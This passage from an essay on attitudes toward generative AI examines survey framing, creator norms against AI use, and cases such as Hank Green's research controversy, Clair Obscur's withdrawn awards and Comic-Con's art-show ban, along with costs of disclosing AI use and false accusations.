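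Most of the 378 visual artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey avoided every kind of generative AI at work, not only image generators. This suggests that they didn't object only to generated pictures, since otherwise many more of them should have been using a chatbot for emails and invoices. Some may have had no need for a chatbot, though. Others may have objected to both products because companies also trained language models on people's work without asking. ChatGPT also makes pictures, so artists who boycott image generators may avoid using it even to word an invoice.

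Neither group of artists represents the profession. The 14 volunteered to try a chatbot, which would have put off people who reject all AI, while the 378 probably included too many people with a grievance. Illustrators in general probably fall between the two, with some rejecting only image generators and others everything that uses the same methods or comes from the same companies.

### What people mean by "generative AI"

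Survey answers also depend on what respondents think the question covers. When a photographer removes a stranger from a beach picture, one tool finds the stranger's outline and another fills the gap with new sand and water. Only the second tool generates anything, but the photographer may use both with a single click. Automatic captions are another borderline case. A model trained on existing recordings produces the text, yet hardly anyone who says they hate generative AI means captions. An illustrator can therefore say she is open to "AI" in one survey and that she dislikes "generative AI" in another.

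Surveys of the general public leave the meaning of "AI" even more open. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that Pew asks the public about general attitudes and avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias". This makes the questions easy to answer, but respondents have to decide which kind of AI they are judging.

In the early years of ChatGPT, Kaiser argued in *"AI" discourse as misinformation* that science fiction was filling this gap. American news coverage usually said just "AI", which confuses programs like ChatGPT with the imaginary machines in films. That explanation looks weaker in 2026, when more than three times as many Americans think first of chatbots as of robots and science fiction. Pew had not asked the question before, so the share who thought first of science fiction in 2023 is unknown.

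Jess Kinghorn makes a similar complaint about the word in PC Gamer's *We need a better name for AI*, with a good example of how a label can mislead. The makers of the 2025 film *The Brutalist* used a voice generator to correct non-native speakers' pronunciation of Hungarian lines. According to Kinghorn, the production team supplied the training data, and no AI-generated images appeared on screen. The film still attracted controversy when people learned that its makers had used AI.

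This reaction fits the framing hypothesis quite well, because the voice tool did not depend on taking strangers' work from the web and it kept the actors' performances instead of replacing them. Some critics may have heard "AI" and assumed something worse. But others may have known the details and still felt that altering an actor's voice is dishonest, so the example doesn't prove that a more precise term would have prevented the dispute. The film's lead actor, Adrien Brody, won an Academy Award despite the controversy.

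People who say they hate generative AI may object to different things: the look of the output, the use of artists' work, the companies, or the loss of jobs. Better terms than "generative AI" would help people discover that they agree about AI-generated captions, but wouldn't settle whether companies should pay for training data.

### Whether different wording changes opinion

The best test of the third prediction would be to describe AI to one randomly assigned group as a maker of pictures and songs, and to another as a tool for medicine, translation and weather forecasts, then ask both groups what they think of it. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this.

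*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) comes closest to addressing this question. It compared ten names for systems that make or support decisions, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". The name changed how people saw the system. For example, they thought "artificial intelligence" suggested more ability than "machine learning" or "algorithm" did. The strongest effects were on how familiar and how tangible the system seemed.

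Wording can therefore influence people's impression of a system. This makes the framing hypothesis more plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because none of the ten names referred to pictures, prose or music. People's associations with "artificial intelligence" have also probably changed since ChatGPT came out.

When Pew asked Americans in 2021 whether AI made them more concerned or excited, concern already outweighed excitement, even though the question's introduction was fairly harmless. It said that AI programs learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, and didn't mention making art. Pew has since dropped that introduction, so some of the later rise in concern may come from the change in wording.

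Other surveys show how much results depend on the answers offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys of random samples of American adults. The table also draws on Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The Annenberg figures come from a different survey in Annenberg's series than the one Roser used.

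| Survey | What it asked about AI | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned or more excited about its use in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg | Effect on the United States over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

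The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 42% across surveys, mainly because only some offered a middle answer. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when they can, as 37% did in Pew's survey.

Most people in the middle seem to lean positive when they have to choose. The negative share rises only 5 points, from 52% in the Pew survey to 57% in the Ipsos survey, while the positive share rises 33 points, from 9% to 42%. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions in different months. Still, a headline using the Pew figures makes Americans look more hostile than one using the Ipsos figures.

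All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, so the result isn't just due to one badly worded question. But comparing them is a weak test of whether people's views depend on which use of AI they have in mind, such as image generation or medicine. The surveys' questions and answer options differed, but all of them asked about "AI" in general.

People answer differently when asked about their own lives. In the Ipsos survey, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, a much more even split than for society. People may think of a helpful chatbot when asked about themselves and of job losses when asked about society. This supports a broader version of the framing hypothesis, that people's answers depend on what the question brings to mind, but generated art may have little to do with it.

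Greater awareness has not made Americans fonder of AI either. The share who have heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Pew's measure of concern was the same in 2026 as in 2023, although awareness rose 15 points over that period. Wilkins (2026) links growing familiarity to growing dislike, but the headline, *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, goes too far. The trends in awareness and concern also don't show what any particular person learned, or whether it changed their mind.

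Opinion is more favourable in much of the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. People in many of these countries can use the same image generators as Americans, so the existence of AI pictures can't be enough to turn a country against AI. People elsewhere may, however, pay less attention to these pictures.

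### Whether scientific results changed opinion

The framing hypothesis also implies that news of AI's success in science should improve its reputation, and there was plenty of such news in 2026. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. In an Ipsos survey that began three days later, 57% of respondents still said that AI was bad for society.

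Nobody can tell whether the manuscripts changed any minds, because no survey asked the same question shortly beforehand. Quinnipiac asked a different question in March and got a similar figure, with 55% expecting more harm than good. All five surveys came before some of the year's most striking results: Microsoft's study of AI diagnosis, published on 22 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

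Such results may not change opinion much, because many Americans already expected AI to help science. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that people were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described a similar combination that month. Someone who already believes that AI will both help discover medicines and eliminate jobs has no reason to worry less about jobs when it helps discover a medicine.

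A proof in number theory is also distant from most people's lives. A treatment that saved a relative would probably make a stronger impression, but only 1% of Americans think of medicine first when they think of AI.

### How much framing explains

Seeing AI as an image, text or music generator seems to explain only a small part of the public's hostility. When Kennedy and colleagues asked people who considered AI's risks high to explain why in their own words, the most common concern was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Those skills may include creativity, but the quality of AI images was not the main complaint. In the same survey, 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

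People can hold many worries about AI without ever having seen an AI picture. ABC News reports that respondents to the Ipsos survey saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and human extinction (a third). Many people also worry about privacy, and 61% of the adults whom Kennedy and colleagues surveyed wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

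Framing might matter most for younger adults, but the differences between their views and those of older people look more like general pessimism about AI than a reaction to its use in art. Sixty-one per cent of those under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults were also more pessimistic about its effect on relationships, by 58% to 40%. Older people were more often unsure, which accounts for part of both gaps. Semafor reports that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good.

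Framing probably explains more of the hostility among creators, particularly when a survey asks about "AI" without naming a task. An illustrator may give a hostile answer because she is thinking of image generators, but a milder one if the question mentions captions or spelling.

Creators may think first of image generators because these are the AI products most likely to affect their work, not because they are misinformed about AI. An illustrator can learn that AI also helps forecast storms, approve of that use, and still object to a company training an image generator on her drawings and offering it to her clients.

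## How creators enforce norms against AI, and why some hide their use

An illustrator who approves of some uses of AI may still keep quiet about them, because her colleagues may not make the same distinctions. Many groups of creators have a norm against generative AI, an unwritten rule that members enforce on one another. Enforcement usually follows four steps.

1. Creators in the group, and often their fans, come to treat AI use as a breach of its rules.
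2. They look for signs of AI, such as garbled lettering in a picture or a chatbot's stock phrase in a script.
3. Somebody whom they expose, or merely suspect, loses fans, a prize or paid work.
4. Others notice and either give up AI or go on using it without telling anyone.

The last step can make a group look more hostile than it is. Suppose 60 out of 100 comic artists condemn AI and 40 see some good in it. If all 60 post their opinion but only 10 of the 40 dare to, 86% of the posted opinions are hostile. A newcomer who takes this as the general view has even more reason to keep quiet. Colleagues don't see survey answers, so fear of colleagues is unlikely to be the main reason almost all of the 378 visual artists said they disliked generative AI.

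### The dispute over Hank Green's research

Hank Green is an American science communicator who has made YouTube videos for nearly 20 years, many of them with his brother, the novelist John Green. His channels together have about 32 million subscribers, according to *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026). He had often criticised AI companies, though he describes himself as "not a pure AI-hater".

On 22 July 2026, Green posted a video about stars with a graphic comparing the sizes of spheres. The graphic was clearly AI-generated and its maths was wrong, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026). Green apologised, said he had found the graphic online in a hurry, and cut that part of the video.

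A week later, in a video about language, he said "I appreciate the pushback" while answering a challenging question. Chatbots often use this phrase when a user corrects them, so some viewers concluded that Green was reading a script written by ChatGPT. He replied on X that he had improvised the line but had used ChatGPT for research. The reply was badly received, and he deleted it.

Green then wrote a long apology on Reddit. He said he had relied too heavily on AI to find scientific papers, and that his wife and brother thought his use of it was unhealthy. He said the habit had "disconnected me from where people are on this" (Pearl, 2026, *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use*). He took a break from his personal channel and two online puzzle games. On 7 August, he said in a video on the brothers' joint channel that his policy was never to use AI as a source or let it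 write his scripts or come up with his arguments.

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the suspicious line. The lasting complaint was about using AI for research, which more than half of the video makers and other creators in Uppbeat's survey accept. Fans may therefore enforce a stricter rule than creators would choose for themselves. But Pearl found many supportive comments as well as angry ones, and it's impossible to tell from Reddit threads what share of 32 million subscribers minded.

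In 2025, Green offended knitters with a video about their craft, and most viewers accepted that as human error. After the AI dispute, some asked whether a chatbot had written that script too, which he denied.

Cobb (2026) writes in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that other creators and the brands that work with them began to reconsider their own use of AI. But admitting to using AI for research doesn't always cause a scandal. Joe Hanson, who presents a science series for the American broadcaster PBS, said he too had used AI to get through complex topics (Randolph, *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*). Hanson volunteered this in an interview, while Green's admission came after viewers accused him of something worse.

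### The prizes that Clair Obscur lost

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025. Within days, players spotted a pillar covered in posters whose text and pictures looked AI-generated. The studio replaced the posters with little comment, and GamesBeat reports that all the AI images were gone within five days of launch.

The discovery had little effect for eight months. That summer, one of Sandfall's founders told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used "some AI, but not much", according to PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur over generative AI*. The game later won nine prizes at The Game Awards, the industry's best-known ceremony.

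On 18 December, it also won Game of the Year and Best Debut Game at the much smaller Indie Game Awards, whose rules exclude any game "developed using generative AI". Sandfall had declared on entry that it had used no generative AI, but confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had. The organisers withdrew both prizes within three days and gave them to *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*. According to The A.V. Club, Sandfall said the pictures were placeholders from a brief experiment in 2022 and had stayed in the game by accident.

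The case involves both AI use and a false declaration, and the organisers could have withdrawn the prizes for the declaration alone. Still, the rule against AI is very strict. It covers how a studio makes a game as well as what players see, so replacing the posters made no difference. Windows Central calls this an impossible line to draw. It also quotes an earlier statement in which Sandfall gave "a firm 'no'" to AI in creative work, so the studio seems to have shared the norm it broke.

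Large teams will find such a rule especially hard to keep. In the 2026 GDC survey, 30% of respondents at game studios used generative AI. If each person's use were independent, a team of five would have a 17% chance of containing no users, and a team of 30 would have almost no chance. The real odds will differ because many colleagues share a studio policy, and the organisers may not object to some uses, such as writing emails. The organisers can't inspect years of work, so they rely on what studios tell them. A studio that admits to one forgotten experiment loses its chance of a prize, which it would probably keep by saying nothing.

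### How artists changed the Comic-Con rules

At San Diego Comic-Con, a huge American comics and pop culture convention, artists enforced the norm against the organisers instead of a colleague. The convention runs an art show, where 116 artists sold more than 800 items in 2025, according to The Beat. Since at least 2024, its rules had allowed AI-generated art only if the exhibitor labelled it and did not offer it for sale, Times of San Diego reports.

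In January 2026, Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who is suing image-generation companies, criticised this policy on Bluesky. The convention changed it less than 24 hours after artists raised the issue, according to Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026). The new rule bans material that AI created "either partially or wholly" and lets only the show's coordinator decide doubtful cases. Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026) notes that several other conventions, including GalaxyCon and Dragon Con, had already taken similar steps.

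The old rule already kept AI pictures from taking sales at the show or passing as human work, but artists still wanted them gone. They seem to have objected to the convention treating AI pictures as art that belonged next to theirs, and perhaps to what the convention might allow next.

Some institutions resist pressure to reject AI art. In July 2026, the gallery Belfast Exposed issued a statement defending its decision to show AI-generated art, and held a public discussion two days later. Creatives were deeply divided over the decision, according to May (2026) in *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*. Norms against AI are harder to enforce when many of the people who would have to enforce them disagree with them.

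### What admitting AI use costs

An AI label lowers people's ratings of a work, and admitting to AI use can also lower their opinion of the person who used it. The evidence for this second effect comes mostly from ordinary workplaces. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, participants imagined using either an AI tool or ordinary software at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell their manager about it.

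Their expectations were realistic. Other participants who read about employees judged those who had received help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who had received help from another source or no help. In a hiring experiment, managers who never used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who frequently used it preferred candidates who did.

That last result suggests that the penalty depends on who is judging. If so, an illustrator whose colleagues mostly refuse AI should expect a heavier penalty than an accountant whose colleagues use it every day, but none of these experiments tested artists judging one another.

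*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with graphic designers among the cases. Clients trusted a designer about a fifth less after the designer disclosed using AI, and trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use.

The penalty for disclosure encourages designers to hide their AI use, while the penalty for exposure discourages it. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and 30% by being exposed. If the chance of exposure is p, concealment has an expected loss of 30% × p, which is less than 20% whenever p is below two-thirds. A designer who uses AI to brainstorm is very unlikely to be exposed, so even a severe punishment gives her little reason to be open.

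Creators with large audiences are more likely to be caught using AI because thousands of people examine every sentence. That helps explain why Green's admission became international news while most creators who use ChatGPT for research never have to justify it.

### How many creators hide their use

Hidden use is difficult to count because people who conceal it from colleagues may also conceal it from researchers. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a 47-country survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, found that more than half of employees who used AI had hidden their use or presented AI output as their own. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, not just creative ones, and some employees may have been hiding their use from an employer that bans AI for security reasons.

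Anthropic used a chatbot to interview 125 creative professionals for *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025). Almost all said AI saved them time, and 70% mentioned trying to manage how their peers would judge them for using it. People who agree to an interview with a chatbot probably like AI more than most, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells one. The interviews still show that many creators who use AI worry about their peers' judgment even when they are pleased with the product.

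Researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many illustrators hide their use of AI. One randomly chosen group would see four harmless statements, such as "I have missed a deadline", and report only how many are true of them. A second group would do the same with a fifth statement added, "I have used AI in work I sold", so nobody would have to admit to it directly. If the averages were 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the second group must have used AI in work they sold. If a direct question produced a lower percentage, the difference would show how many were hiding it. No published study seems to have done this with illustrators.

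The survey of over 2,000 American arts graduates suggests that the penalty influences who uses AI. Just over half of them use it professionally, and Creative Bloq reports that adoption is higher among those who can "afford to take the risk". An illustrator with 20 regular clients can survive losing one who objects to AI, but a beginner with two clients would lose half her income. The norm may therefore restrain beginners more than established professionals.

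Another possible explanation is that creators with more money have better access to AI, or jobs in which it is more useful. Richer Americans in general use chatbots more than poorer ones, and most of them have no audience that might object.

### False accusations and proof of work

People who look for signs of AI often find them in human work. In December 2022, a moderator of Reddit's largest art forum banned the digital painter Ben Moran because one of his pictures looked AI-generated. Moran offered to send the working file, which would have shown the layers he had painted. The moderator replied that even if Moran had made the picture himself, it didn't matter because the design looked so much like AI, and advised him to find a different style.

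In *Not Everything is AI Art*, the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan says that every video he has made in the last couple of years has attracted comments shaming him for AI artwork. Sometimes people misunderstand the technology. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes a headline that implied the director Gregg Araki had used AI in a film, when the tool was a kind of audio processing much older than chatbots.

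Even a good clue produces many false accusations if most work is human. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 video scripts, and a certain phrase appears in 20% of those and 2% of the rest, then 20 AI scripts and 18 human ones contain it. A viewer who accuses everyone who uses the phrase will be wrong almost half the time, even though it is ten times as common in AI scripts. The problem gets worse as people who talk to chatbots every day pick up the chatbots' expressions, a change that the language researcher Daphne Ippolito described to Randolph.

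Platforms can also wrongly accuse creators of using AI, with greater consequences. In January 2026, Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. It invited users to report suspicious tracks and reserved the right to remove music on suspicion alone. Removal on suspicion makes the rule enforceable, since nobody can prove how a stranger made a song, but it leaves innocent musicians dependent on the reviewer's judgement.

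Many artists now protect themselves by keeping sketches, saving layered files or publishing time-lapse recordings of themselves at work. This can take almost no effort for those who draw on a tablet, because some drawing programs record the process automatically. It is harder for novelists, whose drafts may be private or embarrassing. These records are also incomplete proof. A recording of someone drawing doesn't show whether they copied a generated picture on another screen, and since 2024, software has been able to generate a plausible painting process from a finished image.

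Being cleared of using AI may not help a creator much when a deal is at stake. In the summer of 2026, the author Jerry Falade had a $2 million book deal after 14 publishers bid for his book, but it collapsed amid rumours that he had used AI, Axios reports. Falade denied using it and argued that the experienced agents and editors who had read the book would have noticed.

### Why creators defend the norm

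Publishers in the Falade case feared that any use of AI might leave the book and its adaptations without copyright protection, according to reporting that Axios cites. American copyright law protects only what a human author created. A film studio that buys the rights to a novel wants the exclusive right to film it, so doubts about who wrote the text make those rights worth less. A publisher can therefore drop a book even if it doesn't believe the rumour. For the same reason, an illustrator who hides AI use from a client may be selling rights she doesn't have.

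Creators also depend on trust. Hanson told Randolph that for science communicators, trust is "our currency", because the audience often can't check what they say. Viewers who learn that a chatbot found the sources have to wonder what else the presenter didn't check. A strict norm against AI prevents this doubt only if creators follow it, and heavy punishment for honest admissions gives them a reason to hide AI use that viewers want to know about.

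Norms can also preserve a market for human work. Suppose shoppers at a craft fair would pay £40 for a hand-drawn print and £10 for an AI-generated one. If half the prints are AI and nobody can tell them apart, a sensible shopper offers about £25. An artist who needs £30 to cover her time stops coming, which raises the share of AI prints and lowers the price further. Organisers can prevent this by keeping AI prints out. The artists' collective that runs a Christmas market in Belfast banned AI art, arguing that AI cannibalises the work of low-paid creators, according to The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025). Labels would also protect the price if sellers used them honestly.

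Shaming can also keep a group out of a collective trap that its members could not escape individually, much as a union stops members from undercutting each other. In the example of the ten freelance copywriters who all adopt AI because one of them did, none would have to follow if each stood to lose clients or friends by going first. This works only while clients hire from within the group. Shaming among the ten copywriters has no effect on a client who hires a copywriter in another town or uses ChatGPT directly.

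### Pressure from employers and clients

Many creators who avoid AI to keep their colleagues' respect also have an employer or client who wants them to use it. Some of the 378 visual artists who used AI at work said they did so because an employer or client wanted them to. Most of Epidemic Sound's video makers felt pressure to adopt it to stay competitive. Green told his followers that he had been under "a ton of pressure" to produce the video.

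A creator whose employer pushes for AI and whose colleagues punish its use can refuse the work, use AI openly or use it secretly. Secret use satisfies both sides as long as neither finds out, so it should be most common among creators who face both pressures. Where colleagues also use AI, creators have much less reason to hide their own use, and peers can start pressing them to use it.

### Seventeen Chinese painters over five years

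That reversal happened to some of the digital painters in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 17 painters through Chinese social media, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, and interviewed them every year from 2021 to 2025. The painters also rated statements from 0 to 10. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also draws on these interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

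| Year | Painters taking part | Positive about using AI in creative work | Copyright and authorship need clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 2022 | 15 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 15 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 2024 | 14 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7.6 | 9.6 |

The painters were curious at first, when AI image tools were still novelties. By 2022, better generators had filled their social media with pictures they called soulless or worthless, and their attitudes reached a low point. Two years later, most of them were using AI for backgrounds, references or rough sketches.

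The participant numbers in the table come from the 2026 paper. The 2025 paper gives 13 for the last two years, but the 2025 average of 7.57 is possible with 14 whole-number scores and not with 13. Dropouts can't explain the change in attitude. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the average for the 13 painters who took part every year must have risen from at most 1.4 in 2022 to at least 7.9 in 2024.

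Colleagues and clients did much to make AI use seem normal. In 2022, one painter felt "out of touch" if he ignored the AI drafts that colleagues kept posting in their group chat. A year later, another said that people who used to laugh at AI drawings now shared them casually. By 2024, clients asked about AI as if it were standard. The first painter said he still disliked AI art but had no choice, since a picture that took him ten days took AI a minute.

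In this case, people may have acted friendlier to AI in public than they felt in private, the opposite of what happens among illustrators who punish its use. The hobbyists, who had no boss or clients to satisfy, remained more cautious than the professionals. Their overall attitude scores averaged around 6 in 2025, compared with almost 8 for the professionals, although these averages cover only a handful of people.

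Enthusiasm for AI had fallen by 2025. Five of the 14 remaining painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One was making three or four concept drawings a day instead of one a week for about the same pay, and clients asked for more revisions because she worked so fast. Six found AI pictures monotonous. Four described communities split between people who rejected AI and people who embraced it, and one painter muted several group chats because she was tired of both sides.

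Some had settled on private rules about what they let AI do. One hobbyist sketches by hand, lets AI add the base colours, corrects the result and paints the final details herself. A professional uses AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face, because she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work".

The study is too small to predict what illustrators elsewhere will do. Its participants also agreed in advance to talk about AI for five years, and many worked in China's games industry, which prizes speed. But it shows that artists who despise AI can start using it within two years if the people around them do, and that accepting it at work doesn't remove their other objections. Their concern about copyright and authorship rose while their opposition to using AI fell.
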